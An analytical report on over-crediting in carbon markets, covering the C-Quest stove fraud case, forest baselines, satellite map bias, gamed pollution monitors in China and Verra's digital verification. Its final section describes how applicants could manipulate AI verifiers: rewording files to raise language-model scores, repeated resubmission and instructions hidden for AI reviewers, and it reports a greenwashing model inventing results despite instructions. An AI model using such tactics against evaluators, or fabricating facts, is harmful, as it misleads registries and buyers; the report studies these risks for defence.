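Verra's recount may have missed much of the over-crediting. Its figures imply an over-crediting ratio of about 1.5 (15.8 million credits divided by 10.8 million), but independent research on other stove projects found that only 11% of credits were real, a ratio of about 9. If the same were true of the 10.8 million credits left after Verra's recount, only 1.2 million would represent real reductions. The total excess would be 14.6 million credits, of which Verra would have removed about a third. This is only an illustration, because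 C-Quest's stoves may have been better or worse than those in the research.

C-Quest covered the cancellation from credits it still held, so its customers kept theirs. Cancelling unsold credits corrects the total if the developer has enough of them, even when some of the credits already sold came from projects with false data. The timing was lucky, because C-Quest filed for liquidation in February 2025, four months after the cancellation, with liabilities of at least $100 million, according to *Carbon Project Investor C-Quest Hits Ch. 7* (Archer, 2025). If the problem had come out a year later, Verra might have been one of the bankrupt company's creditors.

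### Where the court cases stand

Federal prosecutors charged Newcombe and Goswami with fraud in October 2024, and both deny the charges. Steele pleaded guilty to three conspiracy counts and agreed to cooperate. His plea is strong evidence of fraud, but it doesn't prove what the other two did.

That December a judge delayed the trial while Newcombe underwent cancer treatment (Carbon Pulse, *Poor health of former CQC executive Newcombe delays US fraud trial*, 2024). The government later asked the court to speed up the case, but the judge declined (Quantum Commodity Intelligence, *Judge declines US govt. request to speed up C-Quest case*, 2025). As of August 2025, the next hearing was set for 2026 (Quantum Commodity Intelligence, *Next Newcombe hearing set for 2026 due to former CEO's health*, 2025).

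The CFTC settled with C-Quest and Steele on the day it sued Newcombe. These were its first fraud cases against a carbon credit developer, according to *Willkie Farr Discusses Real Fraud Claims for Fake Carbon Credits* (Larsen, Calabro and Pantano, 2024). The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US investment markets, also filed a civil case.

The Climate Litigation Database lists no verdict in the criminal case, *United States v. Newcombe*, and only the complaint in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Newcombe*. The database may be out of date, because neither case's page has an entry later than October 2024 and it omits the postponements.

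### When buyers have already used the credits

Kariba, the forest project in Zimbabwe that four auditors approved, was harder to correct. It began in 2011. Its developer, South Pole, first estimated that it would generate about 52 million credits, then raised the estimate to nearly 200 million after applying one of Verra's methodologies. According to Ostfeld, even after South Pole learned of major problems, Verra's rules didn't require a new baseline until ten years had passed.

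Investigations in 2023 made the problems public. On 23 September 2025, after a review that took nearly two years, Verra announced that it was cancelling excess credits and seeking compensation for 15,220,520 credits. Credits that buyers had already retired would not change. *Carbon cover up*, an article hostile to Verra in the Zimbabwean newspaper NewsDay, objected that the registry had released neither its review nor the evidence behind its figures. REDD-Monitor made the same complaint about the C-Quest recount.

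A registry can't undo the emissions that a buyer has offset with a bad credit. It can have someone buy and cancel replacement credits, but replacing them one for one is enough only if the new credits represent real reductions. If someone replaced the 15.2 million Kariba credits with credits from other forest projects that had the average over-crediting ratio of 4.1, the replacements would represent only 3.7 million tonnes of real reductions.

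Credits from a lax methodology are even less likely to be corrected. Verra says that credits issued under older versions of a methodology "remain fully valid", and developers can choose whether to recalculate them under the new version. This protects buyers who relied on the rules at the time, and credits would be very risky to buy if registries cancelled them whenever the science improved. But most of the excess in forest projects came from baselines, many of which the rules allowed. Ostfeld proposes a reasonable compromise in which credits from discredited methodologies that are still on the market would expire on a set date. Buyers could not use them after that, but credits already retired would be unaffected.

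Verra's rejection of 37 Chinese rice projects exposed a different weakness, in rules that limit project size. The projects were supposed to cut methane by having farmers use less water, under a methodology open only to small projects. According to Ostfeld, developers split large operations into dozens of nearly identical projects, each just below the limit. The same consultancy wrote many of the files, and many projects won approval on the same day. Some of the irrigation techniques were already common in China, and farmers told investigators they had never heard of the projects.

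Anyone who compared the files could have spotted the splitting, but checking them one at a time might have shown each project within the limit. The oil company Shell acted as authorised representative for at least nine of the projects and used nearly two million of their credits to offset natural gas shipments. Soon after Verra demanded compensation, Shell ended its agreement with the Chinese developer, and Ostfeld says Shell faced no consequences.

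Mass reviews have continued. According to REDD-Monitor's *Verra cancels four tree planting projects in China*, on 12 December 2025 Verra rejected four Chinese tree-planting projects and began reviewing 45 others after allegations that government approval documents were not authentic. In principle, a registry can check an approval by asking the office that supposedly issued it.

### Forecasts for a whole jurisdiction

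The most important reform for forests is VM0048, a methodology Verra released in November 2023. Outside providers now forecast clearing for a whole state or province. A developer can no longer pick a convenient piece of land 650 kilometres away for comparison, or run two algorithms and keep the higher result.

This addresses the main source of the excess credits. Haya and colleagues agreed that the new methodology improved baselines, safeguards and the assessment of permanence. But they warned that it still ignored leakage through markets and across borders and underestimated the risk of losing the forest later. Both flaws could still produce too many credits.

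But a neutral forecaster can also be wrong. Ex ante predictions for jurisdictions without projects differed from measured deforestation by as much as 100%, even though no developer had chosen the data.

It might seem that such errors would cancel out if some forecasts are too high and others too low. They don't cancel completely, because a project can't receive fewer than zero credits. Take two copies of the forest from the first section, in different jurisdictions. Each would have lost 400 hectares without its project and lost 300 with it, so together they saved 200. One forecast is too high and the other is too low by the same percentage:

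| Forecast error | Higher baseline | Credit | Lower baseline | Credit | Total credit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 500 | 200 | 300 | 0 | 200 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 600 | 300 | 200 | 0 | 300 | 1.5 |
| 100% | 800 | 500 | 0 | 0 | 500 | 2.5 |

Baselines and credits are in hectares. With an error of up to 25%, the two projects' credits still add up to the real saving. Beyond that, the total exceeds the real saving, because credits keep rising for the project with the higher baseline while the other project's stay at zero. This happens even though the forecasts are right on average and nobody in the example chose a method or manipulated anything. In practice, the developer with the low baseline may also give up, leaving the market with the over-credited project and losing the other project's real savings.

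A jurisdiction-wide forecast also gives every project in the area the same error. Spreading purchases over ten projects in one province doesn't protect a buyer if the province's forecast is twice what it should be. The limit on the total doesn't help either, because it comes from the same forecast.

Registries could reduce this risk by issuing credits only after comparing a project's losses with those on similar land over the same period. Developers would then carry more risk, since they wouldn't know how many credits they had earned until the period ended. A forecast lets them promise investors a figure in advance, which is probably one reason registries still use ex ante baselines. But if the forecast overstates losses, registries issue credits for emission reductions that didn't happen.

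### Labels for methodologies

The ICVCM, the market's standards council, tries to stop registries competing on leniency. It assesses crediting programmes and their methodologies, and awards its Core Carbon Principles label to those that pass. If buyers pay more for labelled credits, a registry that tightens a methodology to qualify could recover some of the income it loses by issuing fewer credits.

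The label's strictness depends on the council's decisions. In November 2024 the council approved three methodologies for forest protection, two of them from Verra, and two members of its expert panel resigned. The resignations show that experts disagreed strongly about these methodologies, but not who was right. Ostfeld also questions the council's independence, because its governing board includes people with ties to oil companies, their financiers and large buyers of credits.

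In May 2026 the ICVCM approved another standards body and another methodology, and Carbon Pulse's *Voluntary Carbon Market News* (2026) said a wave of credits carrying the CCP label could soon reach the market. The ICVCM's routine oversight concentrates on each crediting programme's controls and leaves individual projects to the registries and auditors. The ICVCM says this oversight "does not provide assurance on every individual CCP labelled carbon credit", but buyers may take the label as a judgement on the credit itself.

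The label can therefore help with a lax methodology, which was the main problem in forest projects. It would have done much less at C-Quest, where staff allegedly falsified survey results, because even a perfect formula would have produced too many credits from those numbers.

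## What changes when satellites, sensors and software replace human checks?

C-Quest's staff could allegedly rewrite survey results because they handled the numbers before the registry received them. Sensors that transmit readings directly to the registry would remove that step. When Chinese cities connected their air-quality monitors directly to a national system, reported particle pollution immediately rose by 35%, although satellites detected no change in the air.

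Automation has done less to stop people from influencing what the instruments measure, such as officials who clean up the air around a monitor but not in the rest of the city. Errors in satellite maps can also distort the estimated effect of a project. No instrument can observe what would have happened without the project, but satellites make it cheap to measure comparison land, which gives registries an alternative to forecasting the baseline.

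### From image to forest loss

A satellite records how strongly each patch of ground reflects several bands of light, including some invisible to people. In the widely used Landsat images, each patch, or pixel, is 30 metres across and covers 0.09 hectares, so 300 hectares of clearing fill about 3,300 pixels. To make a forest map, researchers label a sample of places as forest or not, often by looking at sharper images. They then train a model to predict these labels from the satellite readings and use it to label everywhere else.

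Sanford, Ayers and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Debiasing for Unbiased Parameter Recovery*, built a simple model of this kind using 20,621 labelled points in West Africa. They summarised a year of Landsat readings at each point in 24 numbers, and the model labelled 75% of the points correctly. More complex models do better, but measuring forest loss is harder than mapping forest because clearing is rare.

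Suppose a model labels 95% of pixels correctly, and someone maps clearing by comparing its labels from two years. If the errors in the two years are independent, the model will label 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75% of standing forest as forest in the first year and cleared in the second. The matched control land in the 17-project analysis lost about 0.41% of its forest a year, so false clearing would exceed real clearing by more than ten to one. The problem is smaller in practice because a model often makes the same mistake about the same pixel in both years, and map makers reduce errors by following each pixel through many images. Still, a high overall accuracy score is weak evidence that a map measures loss well.

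Maps of the same forest can show different areas as cleared. *deFOREST* (2025) compares a map made from radar with one made from optical images. In one part of the study area, the radar map had few false alarms but missed a logging trail and part of another clearing. The optical map included all the clearings but also marked scattered patches of standing forest as cleared. An existing map product, GLAD-S2, missed the logging trail too. If developers can choose among such maps, they can use that choice to inflate their claims, just as they can when choosing among baseline methods.

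### From image to carbon

Credits also depend on how much carbon a hectare of forest holds, which takes more steps to estimate. *Wall-to-wall maps of canopy height and aboveground carbon across the Atlantic Forest* (2026) describes these steps for a region of Brazil. Aircraft over São Paulo state fired laser pulses at the forest, a technique called lidar. Part of each pulse bounces off the treetops and part off the ground, and the time between the two reflections gives the height of the canopy.

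Lidar flights are too expensive to cover every forest, so the researchers used 58,800 square kilometres of lidar data to train and test a neural network that predicts canopy height from satellite images, radar and elevation. They applied the network to the whole Atlantic Forest, then converted height into carbon with a curve fitted to 124 plots where field crews had measured the trees.

Each step adds error. The network's heights were wrong by an average of 2.26 metres in test areas it had not trained on, and by 2.8 to 5.5 metres at three separate sites. A global map from Meta and the World Resources Institute had larger average errors of 4.14 metres in the test areas and 3.9 to 13.2 metres at the three sites. At the worst site, a mix of old eucalyptus stands and native vegetation, the global map underestimated height by 42%. Even perfect heights would leave much uncertainty about carbon,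 since height explained only 76% of the variation in carbon among the field plots.

Converting height into carbon can make an error larger. If carbon rises with height to the power of 1.5 (an illustrative figure), a height estimate 42% too low gives a carbon estimate 56% too low, because 0.58^1.5 = 0.44.

Satellite images also lose sensitivity in dense forest. Optical and radar signals respond only indirectly to canopy structure, and they saturate at moderate biomass, so additional wood barely changes the signal. Loggers could therefore remove several large trees from a dense forest, and the lost carbon would leave little trace in the images. Radar with a longer wavelength penetrates deeper and saturates at higher biomass, which is one reason the Brazilian network used it.

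A satellite model can also learn errors from its training data. *Integrating national forest inventory, airborne lidar, and satellite imagery for wall-to-wall mapping* (2026) describes a satellite model trained on biomass estimates that another model had produced from lidar. The researchers compared those estimates with 1,086 independent field plots in the Pacific Northwest and found them slightly too high. The satellite model inherited the bias. Testing it only against other estimates from the lidar model would not have revealed this.

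If the carbon estimate is wrong by the same percentage everywhere, a project's credits are wrong by that percentage too. An error that differs between the project and its comparison land can be worse, because it can make the project appear to have saved carbon when it saved none.

### When map errors differ between project and comparison land

The correction that Mitchard and colleagues proposed for forest maps assumed equal error rates inside and outside a project, but the rates may well differ when project land is steeper or cloudier than the comparison land. According to Sanford and colleagues, satellite methods tend to overestimate forest cover on steep slopes, because an image taken from above captures more trees in a smaller area. The maps in *deFOREST* became less accurate when the researchers removed some of the optical images, as cloud cover would.

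Sanford and colleagues give a formula for the resulting bias. On average,

estimated effect = true effect + Cov(*e*, *X*) / Var(*X*) + Cov(*ν*, *X*) / Var(*X*)

Here *X* is 1 for project land and 0 for comparison land. The term with *e* is the usual bias from comparing places that would have differed anyway. The term with *ν* is the additional bias from errors in the map. In a simple comparison like this one, it equals the average map error on project land minus the average on comparison land.

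Take the forest from the first section, which lost 300 hectares with its project and would have lost 400 without it. Suppose researchers find comparison land of the same size that really did lose 400 hectares, so the only remaining problem is the map. The map has no false alarms, but it misses some of the clearing:

| Clearing detected in project | Clearing detected in comparison land | Project loss on map (hectares) | Comparison loss on map (hectares) | Estimated saving (hectares) |
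|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 240 | 320 | 80 |
| 60% | 80% | 180 | 320 | 140 |
| 80% | 60% | 240 | 240 | 0 |

If 300 hectares are cleared inside a project and 400 in the comparison area outside it, the real saving is 100 hectares. A map that detects 80% of the clearing in both places gives an estimate of 80 hectares, which is 20% too low. If the map detects only 60% inside the project and 80% outside, it misses 120 hectares inside and 80 outside, so the estimate rises to 140 hectares. With those rates reversed, the estimate is zero, so the project appears to have saved nothing.

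Checking the map's overall accuracy would not reveal this, because the map detects 71% of all the clearing when the estimated saving is 140 hectares and 69% when the estimate is zero.

Sanford and colleagues reproduced the problem in a simulation of roads and forest. They assigned forest cover to points at random, so roads had no effect on it. They placed roads more often on flat land, then made the satellite data for sloping land look greener than it should. When they trained an ordinary model to predict forest as accurately as possible, its predictions showed a false link between roads and lower forest cover.

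Researchers can estimate the bias if they know what is actually on the ground at a representative sample of points on both kinds of land. They calculate the map's average error for each kind, then subtract the difference from the estimated effect. In the example, this would reduce the estimated saving from 140 hectares to 100. A small sample makes the correction imprecise, but Sanford and colleagues show how to calculate the number of points needed to detect a bias of a given size.

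They also propose training the model alongside a second one, which predicts from the first model's errors which points had the treatment (here, a road). The first model is penalized when those predictions are right. The strength of the penalty has to be right, because a model that guessed at random would have no pattern in its errors but would produce a useless map.

A model can also fail on land unlike its training data. *Program Evaluation with Remotely Sensed Outcomes* (2024) calls the necessary assumption "measurement stability". For a given outcome and treatment, satellite readings must follow the same distribution in the training data as in the data used to evaluate the programme. A forest project could break this assumption by encouraging farmers to grow coffee under shade trees, if the training data included no such farms and the model labelled them as untouched forest. A partial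 check is to process the images in several ways and see whether the estimated effect stays the same.

Errors in maps of the project areas accounted for only about 2% of the excess credits in the 17-project analysis, but they will matter more if registries start basing credits on a comparison with control land. Matching project and control land by slope and forest cover should help, since similar land is likely to have similar map errors, but it can't balance causes of error that nobody has measured.

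### What happened when China automated its monitors

Chinese cities used to collect their own air-pollution readings and submit them to the central government, which judged local officials partly on the results. Officials could leave out the worst hours or report a lower number. From 2012, the government connected the monitoring stations to a national system that published readings in real time and raised an alert when those from neighbouring stations conflicted.

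In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2019) found the date of the switch for 123 cities with 654 stations. They compared reported levels of PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) just before and after each date. Actual pollution should not jump on the day a station goes online, so a sudden change in the reported levels points to a change in reporting.

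After automation, reported PM10 rose by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the post-automation average, but satellite measurements of haze showed no jump. The stations kept the same equipment for measuring PM10, so the improvement came from making it harder for officials to change the readings, not from better instruments.

Greenstone and colleagues found that the new rules that could have affected the averages, such as requiring at least 20 hours of data a day instead of 12, could not explain the jump. The jump was even larger, at 57 micrograms, among the 84 cities that waited for the official deadline. Other cities might have chosen a date when the air was usually clean, to hide past underreporting.

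Readings for other pollutants support the idea that officials had been cheating. Reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6%, and sulphur dioxide didn't change significantly. PM10 determined a city's official pollution index more than 90% of the time, so officials had much less to gain from altering the other readings. The cheating was not universal, though, as only 33 of the 74 cities that Greenstone and colleagues could assess individually had a statistically significant increase in reported PM10.

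Automation worked less well when the polluter operated the monitor. Many Chinese power plants have automatic monitors in their chimneys that upload readings every hour. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared these readings with satellite measurements before and after July 2014, when stricter limits on sulphur dioxide took effect. The comparison used 35 plants that each made up at least half of the coal generating capacity within 35 kilometres, so that other plants would not dominate the satellite data.

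| Region | Old limit (mg/m³) | New limit (mg/m³) | Change reported by plants | Change in satellite data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less polluted regions | 400 | 200 | −28% | −19% |
| Heavily polluted or populous regions | 400 | 50 | −40% | No significant change |

In the less polluted regions, the plants' reports and the satellite data broadly agreed. In the regions with the strictest limit, plants reported the largest improvement, but the satellite data showed almost none. The original results are in log points, a logarithmic measure of change, and are converted here to percentages.

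The obvious explanation is that some plants falsified or omitted readings when the limit became hard to meet. Penalties for false data had historically been lower than those for breaking the limit. In the strict regions, plants also reported much better compliance after gaps in their data that lasted 19 days on average. But plants could instead have shifted production to units without monitors, which would not have required false readings.

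The evidence for the strict regions comes from few plants. The margin of error on the satellite result runs from a fall of about 17% to a rise of about 22%, so a modest improvement is possible. If the satellite data had matched the plants' reports as closely as they did elsewhere, they would have shown a fall of about 28%. Karplus and colleagues treat the gap as a sign of possible misreporting, which seems right.

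### Cleaner air where and when somebody measures it

People can also make a measurement misleading without altering the data. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency lets many stations measure particle pollution only one day in six and publishes the year's schedule in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used 13 years of satellite data to compare the air around these stations on monitored and unmonitored days.

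Particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days on average, but the gap was more than 7% when a county's recent pollution had been close to the legal limit, and almost zero when its air had recently been clean. Stations that measured every day had no gap, and the gap disappeared when a station on the six-day schedule closed. On monitored days, cities were also 10% more likely to issue warnings asking residents to pollute less.

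The average would be too low even if every reading were correct. Daily measurement solves this but costs about twice as much per station. An unpredictable schedule would also make clean-ups harder to time, which is one advantage of the unannounced back-checks in Gujarat.

When China automated its air pollution monitoring, officials focused on the places around the monitors. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Automated Monitoring on Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets*, used satellite data to compare areas within 3 kilometres of a monitor with areas farther away. After automation, pollution near the monitors fell by 3.2% relative to the areas farther away, while the effect on whole cities was small and statistically insignificant.

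The researchers found 121 government documents from 72 cities that described targeted measures near monitors, such as traffic restrictions and limits on burning coal. The gap between monitored and unmonitored areas was larger in cities that had manipulated their data before automation. This suggests that some officials who could no longer manipulate the data reduced pollution near the monitors instead.

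That was still an improvement on the old system. The 3.2% difference is far smaller than the 35% jump in reported pollution, which suggests that automation removed much more distortion than this response added, although the two figures measure different things. People who lived near the monitors also breathed cleaner air.

A later reform gave officials another way to influence the readings. In 2016, the central government transferred the stations to six private firms, which it selected and paid. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) reports that cities then began giving other business to the firms that ran their monitors. The probability that a city had awarded its assigned firm a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base rate of 12.5%.

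After a city signed such a contract, its reported pollution fell, but pollution measured by satellite did not. Fisman and colleagues estimate that this collusion undid 65% to 130% of the reform's improvement in the cities where it happened. The figure is uncertain because cities didn't sign these contracts at random. But only cities whose leaders were young enough to be promoted increased their contracts with the assigned firms, which fits the idea that officials wanted better readings to advance their careers.

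Copying the Gujarat experiment's central payment and assignment would make auditors less dependent on their clients only if the clients couldn't offer them other work. The Chinese monitors were automatic, but the firms that maintained them had something to gain from pleasing the cities. Officials could also interfere with the equipment, and in Xi'an they stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers.

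### What Verra has automated

Verra is testing digital monitoring, reporting and verification (digital MRV). Verra's *Advancing Digital Solutions, Durability, & Jurisdictional REDD* (2026) lists pilots under five methodologies, which cover carbon capture and storage, renewable electricity, electric vehicle charging, efficient stoves and tree planting. Verra has also digitised 24 methodologies and vetted outside data providers for tree-planting projects.

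The first credits from the pilots went to a solar farm in the Comoros. Verra announced their approval on 19 February 2026, according to Carbon Pulse's *Verra approves first carbon credits under DMRV pilot for high-frequency issuances* (2026). The pilot is meant to let projects receive credits every month or two.

According to SustainCERT (2026), the auditor, the solar farm's electricity data went directly from the source to SustainCERT's software, which looked for gaps and unusual values. The developer reviewed and addressed the problems it flagged. SustainCERT then sent the verified results electronically to Verra, which approved them.

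In the pilots, software collects the data, runs validation checks, applies the methodology's formula and fills in standard reports. Auditors still verify the project, and Verra's staff still review it. Verra says automated checks help reviewers "focus on exceptions rather than manual data checks". Neither Verra nor SustainCERT mentions machine learning in its account. Fixed rules would be enough for many of these tasks, such as finding a missing hour of data or solar power recorded at night.

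Reviews in Verra's new online system took about 127 days on average instead of 169, a reduction of nearly 25%, according to an April update (Verra, 2026). Verra promotes the pilots with a larger reduction, from 163 days to 63, but the update explains that this figure compares a single review in the new system with a traditional review of the same project type. The system also handles the paperwork for projects without digital monitoring, so the averages don't show how much time sensors save. The best evidence for that is one digitally monitored solar project whose verification Verra approved in 12 business days, compared with an average of 38 days for similar projects.

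Verra says that digital monitoring speeds up verification "without compromising rigor", but the results it gives in support measure only speed. In the 63-day example, reviewers raised nine findings instead of 11. That could mean that the software prevented two mistakes before the review began, or that the reviewers missed two problems they would once have caught. Verra could tell which by inserting known errors into old project files and counting how many each process catches.

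Focusing on exceptions makes sense if bad data look unusual. It would help much less against a developer who invents plausible data, as C-Quest allegedly did.

Even perfect data on a solar farm's output would not settle the largest uncertainty, which is whether investors would have built the farm without carbon credits. Suppose the rules give a farm 7,000 credits for its actual output. If its meter reads 2% too high, the registry issues 140 credits too many. But if investors would have built the farm anyway, as they would have built many wind farms, none of the 7,000 credits represents an additional cut in emissions.

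The data providers for Verra's newer forest baselines have no direct financial stake in the number of credits, which Swinfield and colleagues consider a substantial improvement. The Chinese outsourcing reform suggests that registries should also look for indirect stakes, such as a data provider's other contracts with the developers whose baselines depend on its work.

### Which inputs automation improves

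Automation makes it cheaper and faster to check inputs that are easy to observe, such as hectares cleared or electricity delivered. But mistakes in these inputs caused little of the over-crediting in forest projects and probably little of it in wind power.

The largest gains should come from inputs that are expensive for people to observe. Stove sensors could record use all year and replace surveys that staff can rewrite. Satellite models can estimate carbon in forests that field crews will never visit, if somebody checks the estimates against local plots. The air-pollution studies suggest how developers might respond. Developers who know which households have sensors have a reason to repair those households' stoves first, so the readings could all be correct but unrepresentative of other households.

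Satellites measure land outside a project as cheaply as land inside it, so automation can make a better estimate of the counterfactual affordable, even though the counterfactual itself remains unobservable. Swinfield and colleagues report that methodologies for tree planting and improved forest management are starting to base the number of credits issued on the same kind of ex post comparison that the independent evaluations use.

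Such a comparison can be valuable even with a flawed map. The developer in the first section's example received credit for saving 700 hectares when the real saving was 100. The biased map in this section gave an estimate of 140, which is 40% too high but much closer to the truth. But the comparison land in that example lost exactly as much forest as the project would have lost without protection, and no sensor or satellite can establish that for a real project.

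## How could applicants game an AI verifier?

Carbon developers have chosen generous baselines, enrolled land where the rules overestimated their savings and, in some cases, allegedly invented data. They would have the same reasons to do this if an AI verifier checked their claims. Some of these tactics could become easier, because a developer can privately run a similar model and test which claims pass before submitting anything.

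Registries have barely started to use AI carbon verifiers, so it isn't surprising that nobody seems to have publicly documented an applicant gaming one. But authors have put hidden instructions to AI reviewers in scientific papers, and in experiments, language models often gave a paper a higher score after only its wording changed.

| Tactic | Seen in carbon markets? | Why to expect it with AI verifiers |
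|---|---|---|
| Choosing the most generous permitted input | Probably, for forest baselines | Developers would still have a choice |
| Enrolling land with an overestimated baseline | Yes, in California's forests | Developers could screen more land |
| Rewording documents | No known case | Experiments on scientific papers and climate reports |
| Submitting many versions | No known case | Experiments on scientific papers |
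| Hiding instructions to the model | No known case | Real scientific papers and court filings |
| Falsifying data | Alleged, for stoves and oilfields | The model would receive data that are already false |

### When gaming pays

Strategic classification is a branch of machine-learning theory about applicants who change what they submit because they know how it will be judged. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) introduced the basic model with the example of a school that favours children from homes with many books, because the number of books predicts success. Parents who learn the rule can fill the attic with unread books.

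In the model, a player called the Jury publishes a rule that accepts or rejects applicants according to their features *x*. The other player, the Contestant, can replace *x* with different features *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*). Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so an applicant whom the rule would reject gains 2 by changing the outcome. It pays to do so if some acceptable *y* satisfies

*c*(*x*, *y*) < 2

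The Jury has to choose a rule that still judges applicants correctly by their original features after they have responded to it.

Suppose an AI verifier scores project files from 0 to 100. Without gaming, real projects score 71 or more and worthless ones 70 or less. Developers can pay a consultant $2,000 for each extra point, and approval is worth $40,000, so buying fewer than 20 points is profitable. If the pass mark is 71, worthless projects that would otherwise score 52 to 70 can profitably pass. Raising the pass mark to 90 keeps them out, because only projects that start at 71 or more can profitably reach it. But the developer of a real project that starts at 80 must then spend $20,000 to inflate its score, or the project fails.

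If language models cut the price to $400 per point, almost any project can profitably reach 100, and no pass mark separates the real projects from the rest. The verifier is still as accurate on honest files, but altering its inputs now costs less. In carbon markets, that cost varies a lot from one input to another. The usual way to make a satellite image show less clearing is to clear less forest, which is what the credits are for, but rewriting a paragraph about a project's financial difficulties costs almost nothing.

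*On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) notes that gaming harms the decision-maker only when the applicant deserves rejection, since a qualified applicant who games the rule should be accepted anyway. That is true of yes-or-no decisions, but a registry also decides how many credits to issue, so a forest project that saved 100 hectares could game the rule to get credit for 700.

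Keeping the rule secret makes gaming harder but doesn't prevent it. Hardt and colleagues point out that the rule may leak and that outsiders can often work it out from past decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) models applicants who estimate a hidden rule from data they can observe. Applicants may also try to improve their chances without knowing the rule, as *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) assumes. Carbon developers would have plenty to learn from, because registries publish project documents and Verra alone has registered more than 2,400 projects.

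### Choosing the data and the land

If an AI verifier accepts any of several satellite maps, monitoring dates or sets of field plots, developers will probably submit the option that earns the most credits more often than chance would explain. A registry could check for this by running the verifier on every permitted option. If developers chose among four maps without regard to credits, about 25 of 100 files should contain the map that earns the most. The chance of finding 40 or more such files would be less than 0.1%.

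Such a result wouldn't prove bad intent. A map made for a particular region may be more accurate there and also happen to give more credits, so the registry would have to compare the maps with what is on the ground.

Developers are also likely to enrol land where the model overestimates the baseline. California's landowners had only one rule to look up, whereas a developer with access to a forecasting model or its risk map could screen thousands of sites. Suppose 100 forests would each lose 400 hectares without a project, and the model's errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 100 hectares. On average, the largest overestimate among the 100 would be about 250 hectares, so the model would predict a loss of 650 hectares for that forest. If the forest loses 300 hectares with a project, its developer gets credit for saving 350 hectares instead of 100.

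Some forests are more threatened than others, so a high deforestation forecast often means the danger is high. A developer can tell which forecasts are wrong only with local knowledge that the model lacks.

A forecast of how much forest people would clear without a project is hard to test once the project starts, because the project changes how much they clear. A registry could delay a random share of applicants and compare the forecasts for their land with the clearing that follows. If the model overestimates clearing on this land but not on similar land whose owners never applied, developers are choosing land where the model errs in their favor.

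### How far wording moves a score

Wording can affect a language-model judge's decisions, a weakness that satellite maps don't have. The best evidence comes from scientific peer review, where researchers can rewrite a paper without changing the experiments.

In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two language models produce 4,080 rewrites of 120 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Most rewrites changed one of six aspects of style, in a way meant to either help or hurt the paper. Five language models then scored the originals and the rewrites on a ten-point scale.

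The largest average gain for any combination of rewriter, reviewer and style was 0.93 points. Across all combinations, changes meant to raise scores did so by only 0.16 points, and changes meant to lower them did so by 0.14. Combining all the helpful changes raised scores by 0.38 points with one rewriter but only 0.03 with the other. Rewording is therefore not a reliable way to fool every reviewer, but it can decide a borderline case.

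Low scores tended to rise after rewriting and high scores tended to fall. Some of this is probably regression to the mean, since a paper that scored unusually low by chance will usually do better on a second review even if nobody changes it. The experiment also relied mainly on telling the rewriters to preserve the science. Automatic checks covered only items such as citations, code and some of the mathematics, so a few rewrites may have changed more than the wording.

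Telling the reviewers to ignore style didn't solve the problem. A stricter prompt asked them for concrete evidence before giving a high rating and told them not to reward presentation that didn't affect the scientific assessment. It lowered the average score by 1.36 points but did not consistently reduce the effect of rewording.

This could also hurt honest applicants. In one combination, describing the same claims more cautiously lowered the average score by 0.73 points. Verra tells developers to be conservative when they are uncertain, but a language-model judge with this tendency would give lower scores to developers who plainly stated their doubts.

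Other experiments found larger effects when the rewriter could respond to feedback. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 sources, describes one in which repeated changes to presentation succeeded 75.1% of the time and raised scores by an average of 1.21 points out of ten. In another, rewriting added an average of 0.45 points.

In carbon markets, an applicant's wording should influence an AI verifier most on additionality, because developers often explain in prose why their project needs the money from credits. Wording can't change how much electricity a meter records. A registry could test a language-model judge by rewriting old project files without changing any facts or figures, then checking how many decisions change.

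### Greenwashing a climate report

In the experiment closest to carbon verification, Chuang, Chuang and colleagues (2025) used the same language model to score companies' climate reports and to make them look better. *Judging It, Washing It* studied answers about emission targets and progress that 1,416 European companies gave in 2022 to CDP, an organisation that collects climate disclosures. CDP had put 147 of these companies on its "A List" of climate leaders.

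The model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the answers in two ways. It rated each answer from 1 to 5. It also made pairwise comparisons between each answer and 24 others drawn at random, and the score was the percentage of comparisons the answer could be expected to win. Both methods generally gave A List companies higher scores, although the two groups' scores overlapped.

Chuang and colleagues then had the model greenwash the answers of 100 companies that were not on the list. They did this in three ways: with no limits, with an instruction not to present plans as achievements, and with that instruction plus a requirement to keep the length the same.

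| | Original | Accuracy and length limits | Accuracy limit | No limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating (1 to 5) | 2.96 | 3.20 | 3.52 | 3.59 |
| Average pairwise score (0 to 100) | 48.2 | 50.8 | 58.7 | 61.8 |
| Gap to A List, rating | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Gap to A List, pairwise | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

The gap is the average distance that scores would have to move to make the two groups look the same, as a share of the whole scale. A gain of 0.63 on a five-point scale nearly eliminated the difference between ordinary companies and the leaders. Answers with low scores gained the most, and few rose above about 4.

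Greenwashing narrowed the gap by almost the same amount under both methods, but pairwise comparison started with a larger gap and so kept more of it. Ratings clustered around 3 and 4, so a small gain could move a weak company among the leaders, while pairwise scores were spread over the whole scale. With no limits on greenwashing, pairwise comparison kept a third of its original gap and ratings kept about an eighth.

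A registry could use pairwise comparison to decide which files need a closer look, but not to decide how many credits to issue, because a ranking doesn't give a number of tonnes. A company's rank also depends on what other companies do. If the others all greenwashed equally well, the average pairwise score would still be about 50, but a company that stayed honest would fall in the ranking.

The experiment can't fully separate the effect of better wording on the judge from the effect of false information. The greenwashing model sometimes invented results even when told not to, and nobody labelled which changes were false. The strictest condition comes closest to testing wording alone, and its effects were modest. GPT-4o-mini is also far behind current models, so the exact figures may not hold for them.

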